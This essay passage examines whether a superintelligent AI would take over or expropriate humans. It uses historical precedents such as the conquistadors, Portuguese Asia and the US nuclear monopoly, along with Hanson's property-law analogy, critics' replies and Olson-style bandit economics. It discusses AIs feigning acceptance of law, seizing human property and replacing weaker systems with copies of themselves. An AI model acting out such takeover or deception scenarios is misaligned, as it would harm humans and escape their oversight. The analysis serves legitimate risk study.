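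Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 168 soldiers, when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. The empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it was in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic. At a supposedly peaceful meeting, Pizarro took the emperor, Atahualpa, hostage and killed his retinue. The emperor's army held back, perhaps for fear of getting him killed, and Pizarro gave orders through him for months. He later killed Atahualpa, allied with some of the Inca generals and ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca. Manco eventually rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa.

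The Spaniards did all this while fighting one another. Cortés defeated the larger force that came to arrest him and recruited the survivors, and Pizarro's side fought a civil war in the middle of its conquest. These rivalries did not save the conquered, who never managed to turn one Spanish faction against another for long. Kokotajlo admits that this astonishes him. The history bears on Hanson's expectation that competition among many AI ventures would keep the harm tolerable. However, the Spaniards shared a language, a religion and a king, and AI systems from rival companies might have less in common.

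### The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander and later governor, set out to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and shut other traders out. He usually had about a thousand men. His enemies had gunpowder too, and sometimes more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo notes that neither plague nor civil war explains his success, although he often exploited local conflicts to gain allies. He may therefore be the best evidence that a modest advantage is enough, but historians have seriously questioned how much he achieved.

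Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (Roger Lee de Jesus, 2021) dates the capture of Goa to 1510, Malacca to 1511 and Hormuz to 1515. In 1513 Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, so one of the main trade routes stayed open.

De Jesus finds that the Portuguese were clearly superior only at sea. They had ships strong enough to fire heavy guns, while few Asian states had a navy and some local ships were built without iron nails. On land their advantage was occasional, and it shrank with distance from the fleet. In 1547 Governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men to fight a Gujarati army of around 5,000. The Gujaratis retreated, and Castro chased them until he realized they were drawing him away from his boats. He returned to the shore, and the Gujaratis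 declined to attack him there.

Old accounts also exaggerate the odds. Some chroniclers describe about a hundred Portuguese defending the city of Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. De Jesus puts the attackers at 5,000 at most and the Portuguese at about 130, with the small army of Cochin on their side. On those figures, the Portuguese were outnumbered by less than 40 to 1 rather than 800 to 1, even before counting their allies. Accounts of other sixteenth-century battles probably contain similar exaggerations, which matters when using them to measure how far skill can make up for numbers.

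The Portuguese lead did not last. Chinese forces captured some Portuguese cannon, copied them and used the copies to help defeat a Portuguese fleet in 1522. By 1546 a Portuguese official could identify more than 130 cannon bearing his king's arms in the states around Cochin. Hanson expects this kind of leakage to limit anyone's lead. But leakage protects the weaker side only if it is faster than the conquest, and in Mexico the main war was over in little more than two years, before the Aztecs could learn to make steel or breed horses.

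Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by winning local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. The Portuguese fit this description, since they rarely campaigned inland or considered confronting an Indian sultanate directly. De Jesus thinks that comparing them with the Spaniards in America is "of little value", because the circumstances were so different. Albuquerque's career shows that a small group with a narrow advantage can control ports that much trade depends on, but not that it can rule the states behind them.

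### Conquests that failed

Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked his cases. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted there would be similar stories from the same period, and found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching. Three such conquerors from one small part of Europe within thirty years are hard to explain by luck. He also pointed out that the Spaniards attacked the two largest empires in the Americas and beat both.

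This is a good answer to the charge that he had picked lucky generals from all of history. But he looked for another success, and a search for failures would have worked just as well. When a listener at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world. Portugal and the Habsburg rulers of Spain spent huge numbers of men and sums of money in North Africa and gained almost nothing, according to *Empires of the Weak*, a review in Asian Review of Books of a later book by Sharman.

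How much selection bias matters depends on the claim. Kokotajlo wanted to show that a small force can *occasionally* take over a large region without starting out stronger than everyone in it, and a single real case is enough for that. The conquest of Mexico is such a case, though it relied on 80,000 or more allies. To estimate how often small forces succeed, he would need a list of all the attempts, including little-known ones. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that stories are a bad way to predict the future, because they are too specific to be probable and make causes look simpler than they are. Correcting for selection bias therefore favors Hanson, since a full list would make takeover look rarer than three famous victories do.

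### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, but it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. The new weapons were far more powerful than any earlier explosive, and the war had left the American economy stronger than any other. Some American officials talked as though these advantages were decisive. In September 1945 the secretary of state reportedly told his Soviet counterpart that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the stalling continued.

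One reason is that the United States had few bombs and few ways to deliver them. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, lists 6 weapons for 1945, 11 for 1946, 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, gives lower figures of about 50 in June 1948 and 170 in 1949, perhaps because he counts earlier in the year. Only 22 bombers could carry the bombs in 1947. The bombs were so secret that officers drawing up one war plan assumed at least 100 would be available, about twice the real number. Bomber crews had outdated and often inaccurate information about their targets, and they would not have had enough fuel to return from some of them.

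The Soviet Union and its East European allies also had much larger armies, with 250 divisions in 1948 against fewer than 20 on the Western side. The West would have had to rely on bombing to stop an invasion of Western Europe, and American planners doubted that this would work. Their Harmon Report of 1949 estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but might "unify the people, and increase their will to fight".

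In Mexico, Cortés attacked an empire whose subjects and neighbors were ready to join him, so each victory made him stronger. The American planners, by contrast, expected an atomic attack to unite the survivors against the United States. The United States could destroy cities with its vastly better weapon, but it had no army of allies to govern what was left.

Several senior American officers still argued for a preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could attack the United States, according to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000). In 1947 an official evaluation of atomic tests recommended preparing for such a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider it, but acknowledged that the decision was political. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation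 for peace".

Preventive war never became policy. Gentile attributes this to disagreement over what would justify an attack and to most Americans' belief that their country should not attack first. The air force removed General Orvil Anderson from his post at the Air War College in 1950 after he publicly recommended preventive war. President Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against reading too much into such statements because they project the later doctrine of deterrence onto years when the military was planning to win a nuclear war, not merely to discourage one.

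Historians' military and political explanations have different implications for AI. The shortage of bombers, runways and maps supports Hanson's view that one great invention seldom brings general dominance, because its owner still needs many ordinary things to use it. Such shortages, like the weak links that limit economic growth, would offer less protection against an AI that was improving at almost everything at once. The political restraint came from a president, a chain of command and a widespread belief about who may start a war, so it is reassuring only if a powerful AI has similar motives or answers to people who do.

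The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, partly because rivals had started early. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had all decided to build a bomb during the Second World War, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. This again fits Hanson's account of leads that leak away. But leakage did not protect the Soviet Union during those four years, when it had no bomb of its own to answer with.

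### Miller's catalogue of precedents

James Miller, an economist who wrote guest posts during the 2008 debate, used historical analogies to argue against the optimists. His essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical precedents for each, to show that the fears extend familiar patterns and are not just fantasies. He begins with unequal power, and his examples include the conquistadors, the Norman conquest of England and the Bolshevik seizure of power in Petrograd.

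The British East India Company is especially relevant because Hanson treats firms as a reason not to worry. It began as a trading business, acquired an army, and came to rule large parts of India through military victories, alliances and the right to collect taxes, long before the British government formally did. Miller compares it to AI systems that people introduce to manage trade or finance, and that gradually come to control the information and resources a society depends on, without any decisive battle.

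Miller also describes the fall of China's Ming dynasty. In 1644 rebels captured Beijing and the emperor killed himself. A Ming general, Wu Sangui, then allied with the Manchus from beyond the Great Wall and let them through a pass. The Manchus helped him defeat the rebels, then took the capital and put their own emperor on the throne. The Tlaxcaltecs had made much the same mistake when they allied with Cortés. Miller imagines a government that calls on a powerful AI in an emergency and later finds that it can't remove it.

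Miller's third example, one of the bleakest, is the British colonization of Australia. The settlers took land from small, dispersed Aboriginal communities, changed the ecosystems those communities lived on, and treated their values and institutions as negligible. The colonization did not depend on any one brilliant conqueror.

Most of these examples could also appear in a list of reassuring cases. The East India Company remained subject to a stronger power, the British government, which took over its territories in 1858. The Manchus kept much of the Chinese state and worked with local elites. Miller's section on unequal power omits the American nuclear monopoly, and it attributes the fall of the Aztecs to "a tiny coalition", though the coalition had at least 80,000 warriors. Miller collected cases in which the stronger party did what people fear AI will do, so the number of cases doesn't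 show how often stronger parties behave that way.

Hanson's comparisons have the opposite bias. The firms that economists study mostly operate under working courts and governments, while companies that conquer their customers are studied as part of the history of empires. Anyone who uses "firms" as the reference class has to decide whether to include the East India Company. A fairer method would define the class before looking at how its members behaved. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several reference classes for AI disasters and knew of no earlier attempt.

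### Labor, land and similar minds

The Spaniards in Mexico did not speak the local languages, so for years they left most local rulers in place and relied on them to collect tribute and organize forced labor, as the Aztecs had done. Conquerors who live off other people's work have a reason to keep those people alive and some reason to bargain with them. The settlers in Australia mainly wanted land and had much less use for the people living on it. An AI that could run its own factories and power stations might need human labor even less. This limit of the comparison favors Hanson's critics, because defeat by an AI that could do without people would probably be harsher than the conquests suggest.

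The conquerors' dependence on other people before their victories supports Hanson's view. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque all relied on local allies, and an AI that started with few resources would probably need human help too. People could stop it by refusing to help, but they would have to recognize the danger in time, which the conquistadors' allies failed to do.

All these episodes also took place within one species. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, so their victory came from differences in equipment, experience and circumstances. A superintelligence would have those advantages and also a mental one, which no human conqueror has had over a whole people. The closest precedent is the gap in intelligence between humans and other animals. This supports Hanson's critics on how large an advantage could become. The conquests provide little evidence about what an AI would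 want, since the conquerors' desire for gold, land and converts was a human one.

The losing side could also learn from the winners because their minds were similar. Chinese gunsmiths could copy a Portuguese cannon soon after its capture, and Manco Inca learned enough about the Spaniards to destroy four of their columns. People could study a superintelligence's machines and tactics too, but if they lost because it thought better than they did, they could not copy that advantage from a captured weapon.

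## Generations, property and law when one side becomes far stronger

The working adults of a rich country could easily overpower its retired people, yet they let the retirees keep their houses and savings. In 2012, Hanson used this arrangement as a model for living with machines much more capable than us. He was replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that superintelligence would arrive within centuries unless something prevented it. Chalmers defined superintelligence as a mind as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

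Chalmers worried that self-improving AIs would compete with people for resources and act on different values. Hanson answered that older generations have always had both worries about younger ones. Old people's abilities decline while the young inherit better tools, so older people bargain from a weak position. They also want their descendants to keep the family's religion and customs, and are often disappointed.

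Rich societies deal with the conflict over resources through savings and contracts. People save in middle age, and strangers mostly honor the promises made to them, although crime, fraud, taxes and inflation reduce what savers receive. For the conflict over values, Hanson suggested bequests that pay later generations to preserve particular loyalties. At 3% interest, $1,000 grows to about $369,000 in 200 years, so even a small bequest could eventually fund large payments. Courts enforce few such terms today. Hanson wanted them to enforce contracts about both resources and values consistently, so that our descendants would hesitate to break one for fear of weakening the others. He thought this far more workable than Chalmers's ideal of proving that an AI, and every AI it builds, will always have good values.

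Hanson also argued that ordinary growth would produce superintelligence within a few centuries, so Chalmers had described nothing new. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers objected that this ignored the timing. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years, a large gain but far smaller than the difference between a mouse and a human. He thought economic and cultural growth might do more, but saw little reason to expect a gain of that size so soon. Timing also affects the comparison with human generations. At three points a decade, children born 30 years after their parents would score about nine points higher, while a self-improving AI could open a far larger gap between parties who are alive at the same time.

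### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson had made the case for law three years earlier, in *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009). He had asked his students what kind of future robots they wanted, and most wanted them weak, stupid and easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop that month would accept very capable robots, but mostly agreed that giving them the right values was very important. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

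He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most people would want a place where they could sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and live without much fear of robbery or murder. Few would look for a nation of short, sickly people or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about selling skills, but just as much about safety.

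Hanson compared the early period of AI to choosing a place to work. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, we should want them to be able, law-abiding partners. He compared the later period to retirement, when people will have little to offer and will mainly need the robots to respect their property. He wrote that if robots keep the peace with us under the same law that they use among themselves, our "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place from which to watch a very strange world.

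If world output grew a thousandfold and people received only 1% of it, they would together have ten times as much as the whole world produces now. But this comparison assumes that they could buy what they needed. Hanson noted that we have reason to dislike immigrants who want the same limited goods as we do, such as uncrowded hiking trails. AI systems might likewise want land and energy, and could bid up the prices of both.

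Retiring abroad is also safer in one important way than living under AI would be. A retiree who dislikes the new country can leave, and usually has a home government that would object to mistreatment. If AI systems ran the whole economy, people would have nowhere else to go.

### Why the young do not rob the old

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson considered why working adults don't kill all the retirees and take their wealth. He wrote that economists give more weight to legal punishment and social disapproval than to morality and affection, which many people would cite. Anyone organizing such a "grabby" revolution would also have to worry that a successful first seizure would make the next one easier, and that the winners might be its targets.

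Retirees have some further protections. They vote, and many have children among the people who would be robbing them. They hold their houses and shares under the same laws as everyone else. Most importantly, workers expect to grow old, so a rule that let the young rob anyone over 70 would threaten every worker who hoped to reach that age. An AI will never become a human, so a rule that allowed robbing only humans would threaten AI systems only if somebody later extended it.

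The comparison also assumes that people have savings. Most people today live on wages and own little of what an AI economy would need, such as computers, energy, patents and land. Hanson wrote that if AI suddenly took most jobs, many of these people might starve without charity. He proposed insurance that would pay out only in that event, from a worldwide portfolio of those assets. This could give people something to retire on, but they would still need someone to enforce the policy.

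### What Chalmers, Sotala and Yampolskiy objected to

Chalmers replied that two problems arise from the "enormous differences in power" between people and superior AI, differences he did not find between old and young people. People may have too little to offer to outweigh what AI systems would gain by not cooperating, and the systems may have little incentive to respect human law. Both problems depend on the systems' motives. Even if those motives were much like ours, Chalmers thought it far from clear that the systems would respect legal stability, and he cited encounters between indigenous societies and invaders. He concluded that Hanson's approach would still require AI with suitable values.

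Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reviewed proposals for controlling AI as capable as humans across the board, including Hanson's. They considered the idea that people might keep a small part of the world's wealth and "retire", but warned that AI systems might have no reason to keep people around once they had negligible power. They gave several more specific objections:

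- **Trade may not pay enough to live on.** Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed.
- **The stronger side may prefer another partner.** Even if AI systems gained from trading with people, they might gain more by replacing them with something better to trade with. People already clear forests, and the species in them, to build homes.
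- **Legal dealings can still ruin people.** A much cleverer trader could sell people addictive products or talk them into a series of bad bargains until they had almost nothing left, without ever stealing from them.
- **An AI could pretend to accept the law.** Societies often fail to instill values in their own members, and back up their efforts with threats of punishment that might not work on a much stronger AI.

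Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that law needs strong enforcement to work as a safeguard, and that people could not enforce it alone once AI systems had great power. Some of the enforcers would therefore have to be AI systems that already had acceptable values, a requirement Hanson hoped to avoid. They also argued that integrating AI into society requires a fairly slow takeoff, because a small group of systems that quickly became powerful could take control. They recommended focusing on making AI safe.

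### The argument from an unprecedented imbalance

These objections belong to a more general argument against applying human institutions to superintelligence:

1. Law and property protect a weaker party when it can help to punish violations, can leave, or has something the stronger party needs.
2. Human history includes only a limited range of power imbalances, because both sides have always been human.
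3. A self-improving AI could become stronger relative to people than any human group has been relative to another.
4. People might then be unable to punish it, escape it or offer it anything it needed.
5. The success of human institutions is therefore weak evidence about how such an AI would behave.

The first premise leaves out people who are protected without meeting any of its three conditions. Babies can't punish anyone, leave or do useful work, yet the law protects them because powerful adults care about them. The premise needs a fourth condition, that somebody powerful cares about the weaker party. This makes Chalmers's point more important, because whether an AI would care about people depends on its values. It also creates a difficulty for Hanson. If he is right that punishment restrains people more than altruism does, his reassuring cases depend heavily on the weaker side's ability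 to punish, which an extreme imbalance would remove.

Human history provides some evidence about large imbalances of power, including the conquest of Mexico. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells AI training environments, examined several cases and found that conquerors have tended to take more from societies much less sophisticated than their own. The British left some Indian royal houses in possession of their lands until 1948. The United States took far more from Native Americans, and British colonists in Tasmania took everything. Assadi included Tasmania as the most plausible case he knew of in which taking everything was clearly in the stronger side's interest. A handful of cases can't establish a trend, but extending this one to superintelligence would give a worse forecast for humans than assuming that history offers no guidance.

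Nobody has observed the third premise, and it could be false, since AI might stop improving or people might improve along with it. The conclusion also makes retirees and contracts less reassuring without showing that AI would harm anyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is similarly cautious about what he calls the "second species" argument, that sharing the Earth with a more powerful species would be frightening. He finds it useful as a short statement of the risk but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

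The argument shifts some of the burden of proof back to Hanson, who had asked people who think AI is exceptional to show why. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit complained in February 2026 that economists often change the numbers in their models of an AI economy but keep the basic structure without saying so. He accepted that this had mostly worked for earlier technologies. But a model that assumes secure property can't be used to show that property will remain secure.

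### Would AI systems fear the precedent?

Assadi has given the fullest reply. Suppose many AI systems hold property, sign contracts and invest. If some of them robbed people, the others might fear that they would be next. They would work and invest less, and everyone would become poorer. AI systems could therefore protect human property out of self-interest, even if they disliked people and had no use for their work.

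Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, whose total wealth, apart from federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it all, and would win a war if the Alaskans resisted. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. He also cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalized industry and requisitioned crops. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd together lost almost 60% of their population.

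The Russian figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a civil war was going on and the Bolsheviks took property from most of the population. A revolution against people alone would leave AI systems' property in place, so the collapse might be much smaller.

The fear of setting a precedent would not have to be strong to deter AI systems from seizing people's property. Suppose people own 1% of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. By taking people's share, the AI systems would become about 1% richer. They would lose on average if this raised their own risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point. If people still owned half of all wealth, the same seizure would double the AI systems' holdings, and they could accept up to 50 percentage points of extra risk. People's property might therefore be safer once they owned only a small share. This calculation covers only the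 motive of getting richer. An AI might also attack people because they could switch it off or build a rival.

In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), an interview for the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked why AI systems couldn't protect property only for those who do useful work. That would leave human property unprotected without putting a working AI's property at risk. Assadi answered that working AI systems would eventually become obsolete too. If there are three generations of AI, A, B and C, each more capable than the last, the A systems can see while they still have jobs that B and C will replace them. Under a rule that only workers may keep their property, the A systems would lose theirs as soon as they stopped being useful.

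This makes AI systems much more like human workers who expect to retire. The comparison depends on progress continuing after people have become obsolete, and on old systems keeping their property and their separate identities. Filan pointed out that developers could design AI to be easy to upgrade, so A might turn into C instead of being replaced by it. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded as well. People may be harder to upgrade, since nobody designed the human brain for it.

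Filan then imagined AI systems that would never become obsolete and did 60% of the world's work, while weaker AI systems did the other 40% and people did none. Assadi suggested that the weaker systems might go on strike if the strongest ones robbed people. Filan replied that the strongest could destroy the weaker systems and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors could never replace a workforce that way. Assadi thought the weaker systems might threaten to blow up their own data centers, and that small, cheap systems might always be best for simple jobs. Neither man could settle the question, because it depends on how well the owners protect the computers and how many kinds of AI the economy needs.

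Assadi also compared Amazon with someone selling ice cream on a beach. The seller may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon doesn't take the ice cream. But a government that is stronger than Amazon and answers to voters protects the seller. Indians had much less protection like this when the East India Company ruled parts of India. Assadi's comparison shows that a far more sophisticated party need not rob a less sophisticated one while somebody stronger enforces the law, but not what happens when the most sophisticated party is also the strongest.

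How people treat animals is a harder case for Assadi. Following the AI researcher Katja Grace, he argued that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. If we could, we might give them something in return for cleaning the insides of pipes. People and AI can communicate, so they don't face this obstacle, although Filan suspected that AI systems might develop ways of cooperating that people couldn't follow.

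Filan also asked why people kill pigs if they should be worried about setting an example for AI. Assadi replied that animals don't respect one another's lives either, and that most people have never thought about how AI might treat them. But Filan's impression was that even most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarian, though they know about the possible precedent. AI systems might take that risk more seriously, especially if they expected more capable successors soon, but the human example is discouraging.

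### Laws that left people out

Strong groups have often kept reliable laws for themselves while excluding others. The Cherokee are an especially difficult case for Assadi because they had done much of what a weaker party is supposed to do. They had treaties with the United States, and by the late 1820s they had a written constitution and courts. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery. The federal government then forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west.

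Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even from the American government's point of view, because it made other tribes less willing to trust American promises and worsened later wars. He blames it on racism and a shortage of police to keep settlers off the land. He may be right about the consequences of removal, but they came too late and affected Georgia's settlers too little to protect the Cherokee. White landowners in Georgia, some of whom got their land through the seizure, had little reason to think that their own farms would be next, because the line between them and the Cherokee was clear.

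Under American slavery, some people had secure property, while enslaved people in the same towns could generally own nothing under the law and the courts treated them as property. After Nat Turner's rebellion of 1831, Virginia's legislature debated whether to end slavery because it was so dangerous, but decided to keep it. Assadi recalls that somebody compared the practice to tiger farming, in which the owner takes the profit and the neighbors share the risk. Slaveholders feared revolt but had little fear that their neighbors would enslave them.

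Assadi's counterexample is Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the confession that begins "First they came". He supported Hitler at first, but became an opponent when the regime began to target members of his own church who had Jewish ancestry. The persecution had spread further than he expected. His case shows that expropriators can't always be trusted to stop, but he understood the danger too late for it to restrain him. The precedent would protect people only if powerful AI systems foresaw the danger to themselves before the first seizure.

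Slavery also suggests a reason for giving AI systems rights. Hanson and Assadi both warn that AI systems denied any rights might unite against people. Hanson expects that easy copying would keep AI wages close to what it costs to run the systems, so their owners would lose little by freeing them. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides could profit from repeated small exchanges. In a discussion of the paper, they say that much depends on whether people can still produce something worth trading for. Assadi's argument doesn't require such trade, but it relies more on the fear of a precedent.

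### Rival AI systems and a slowly widening gap

Hanson expects many organizations to supply many AI systems, each with competitors of similar ability. One reader of Carlsmith's work defended this view, arguing that the smartest people could probably defeat everyone else if they united, but never do because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. AI systems might be just as divided. Assadi adds that even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a deal when they hide information or can't guarantee their future behavior.

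Division among the strong does not necessarily protect the weak. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the late eighteenth century, yet they divided Poland among themselves until no Polish state remained. Each had a reason to stop the others from taking all of it, but dividing it kept the balance between them just as well as leaving it alone. Rival AI systems could divide human property in the same way. People would be safer if at least one strong party gained by defending them, or cared about them. Another of Carlsmith's readers similarly argued that unless many AI systems were well aligned, a lack of unity among them might make no practical difference to people.

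A slow takeoff would give people and AI time to adapt. Assadi expects AI to be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others for a long while, so the two would work together. By the time AI systems no longer needed people, they would have built up savings and contracts under human law and would stand to lose from replacing it. He admits that property rights offer little protection if one system quickly becomes stronger than the rest of the world combined.

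In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of an explosion driven by software improvements alone at 5% to 10%. His estimate depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. An explosion requires *r* to be above 1, the same threshold as in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy. Assadi thought *r* had about an even chance of being above 1 in recent years. But researchers were also getting more chips and data in those years, and a very fast takeoff would leave no time to build many more chips, so he expected *r* to be lower in such a takeoff. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had doubled, which gives some reason to think his estimate is too low, although Anthropic's computing power was also growing.

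Even a slow takeoff could end with the same imbalance as a fast one. It would give people time to buy assets, write laws and test AI systems, and it would give AI systems more to lose by breaking those laws. But once people could no longer enforce their rights, they would depend on the AI systems' motives or on the systems' fear of setting a precedent. Hanson hoped that emulated human brains would remain competitive at many tasks, so that the most capable minds would not all be alien. That would narrow the gap for the emulations, but biological people would still face minds much faster than their own.

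### Descendants and strangers

Hanson also replies that people should be just as worried about their human descendants. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Hanson, 2023), he argues that human cultures are very flexible and have changed at roughly the speed of technology and the economy. He expects this speed will probably rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring a thousand years' worth of cultural change. People could then live alongside descendants with much more power and very different values, even if nobody built a dangerous AI.

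This is an answer to critics who treat obedient, unchanging descendants as the normal alternative to AI, but it does less to restore confidence in property rights. Hanson concedes that a single AI that improves very quickly is less likely than a whole changing society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He also writes that even without such an AI, hopes of a peaceful retirement are "far from assured" if culture changes that fast. Human children also start out weak and depend for years on older people, who teach them a language, customs and rules, whereas a newly copied AI could start out stronger than its makers.

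Hanson sees the extra fear of AI as a form of "othering", treating a group with suspicion because it seems different. Carlsmith took this accusation seriously in a January 2024 essay. In his reconstruction of Hanson's reasoning, people fear future AI more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to kill people and seize property, and to want a future that we would consider worthless. Hanson believes neither is true, so he attributes the extra fear to favoritism toward one's own group.

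Carlsmith first objects that some differences are good reasons for fear. If you don't like murder and your neighbor Bob does, you are right to worry about him gaining power. Carlsmith also points out that the people most afraid of AI, such as Yudkowsky, fear what it would do. They generally don't care whether a mind is made of silicon and are willing to value the welfare of conscious machines.

Carlsmith finds Hanson's claim that AI will resemble people "under-argued". Hanson expects companies to design AI systems to fit jobs that humans used to do, and to test them for deception. But a system can learn to do a human job without acquiring human values, just as an employee can follow company rules without believing in them. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that laws against killing or overthrowing people will still bind AI systems once they have most of the "hard power", meaning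 the ability to get their way by force. Chalmers found the same weakness in the comparison with generations.

Carlsmith is more troubled by the claim that future humans will be alien to us. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have their own values, whatever those are. A civilization devoted to creating suffering would also be glad that nobody had prevented it from existing. The useful test is whether the Greeks, after learning and thinking more, would approve of what we became. If Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have gone against values he would have come to hold.

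Hanson denies that reasoning of this kind has driven most changes in values. Carlsmith answers that if our descendants' values would horrify us even after full reflection, we would have a reason to control the future more. Yet this makes him uneasy, because people who try to control what later generations value can easily become tyrants. In his next essay, he calls parts of Hanson's critique implausible but says it points to "a real discomfort". His unease is about how far people may go in shaping minds that don't yet exist, and it would remain even if the danger to human property and lives were as great as Hanson's critics believe.

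## Rulers, bandits and traders: why the strong might spare the weak

Rulers who could take everything their subjects own have often taken only part of it, because people who expect to lose everything have little reason to produce anything. The economist Henry Thompson applies this reasoning to AI in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first circulated in November 2025). He assumes a superintelligence that seeks resources and gives human welfare no weight, and asks what it would do as people lost their protections one by one.

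In his example, the AI wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc, and people own the zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Because the AI doesn't care about people, they are safe only if robbing them isn't worthwhile for it.

### Punishment and escape

Thompson begins with a government that can still punish theft. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, then to trade, and last to steal and be punished. It will therefore trade if it expects people to punish theft, which they will do if punishment costs them less than the theft. If a theft costs people 50, and recovering the zinc and penalizing the AI costs 30, they will act, and the AI will foresee this and trade. If acting costs 70, they will tolerate the theft. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would be too expensive.

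The balance could shift against people over time. Thompson's suggested punishments include limiting an AI's electricity and cutting off its internet access. These punishments would hurt people more as the economy came to rely on the AI.

He next supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that several equally strong AIs each control a territory. People can respond to theft by moving their work to a rival's territory. The local AI then has another option, which Thompson calls skimming: it takes little enough that people stay. It gains most in a single year by stealing everything, less by skimming, less again from what remains after people leave, and least by trading. So it never trades, but it skims instead of stealing if:

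d ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

S is the gain from stealing everything, T is the yearly gain from skimming, and s is what the AI can still get each year after people have left. The discount factor, d, is how much next year's gain counts compared with this year's, and it is close to 1 for a patient AI.

An impatient AI steals everything in the first year, and people leave only after that. Being able to leave doesn't prevent the first theft, but it limits later ones if the local AI can't stop people from leaving and the rival AI takes less. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent.

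### Olson's settled bandit

If the AIs collude, or one becomes much stronger than the others, people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows an argument for this case from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993).

Olson had been reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country and kept a large share of the taxes they collected. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and had defeated the army of White Wolf, a roving bandit. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he took their money continually and the bandits soon moved on.

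A roving bandit has no reason to leave his victims anything, since he won't be there to benefit. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can tax the same people for years, so he gains by leaving them enough to work and invest. He will also pay for roads or public order. If he collects a third of national income, he profits from spending another dollar on them as long as it raises national income by more than three dollars. Olson called this stake in the country's income an "encompassing interest" and compared the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

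Suppose an AI can either take everything people have, which yields 100 once and leaves them unable to produce anything more, or tax them 40 every year. If each year's gain counts for a fraction d of the previous year's, the tax is worth 40 + 40d + 40d² + … = 40 ÷ (1 − d). This is more than 100 if d is above 0.6, and it reaches 800 at a d of 0.95. If people recovered enough for the AI to take another 20 every year after the first theft, d would have to be above 0.75 for the tax to be worth more.

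Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Olson similarly thought subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, because a ruler who expects to lose power soon gains by seizing their property now. But an AI whose files could last indefinitely might still expect a rival or a newer model to displace it within months.

Fast growth would also weaken the AI's reason to wait. If it could invest what it seized in an economy growing by more than 67% a year (doubling in about 16 months or less), 40 received next year would be worth less than 60% as much as 40 today, and the AI would do better to take the 100 now and invest it. Hanson expects the economy to double every few months or faster. In such an economy, even an immortal AI might not wait for taxes unless human output grew nearly as fast.

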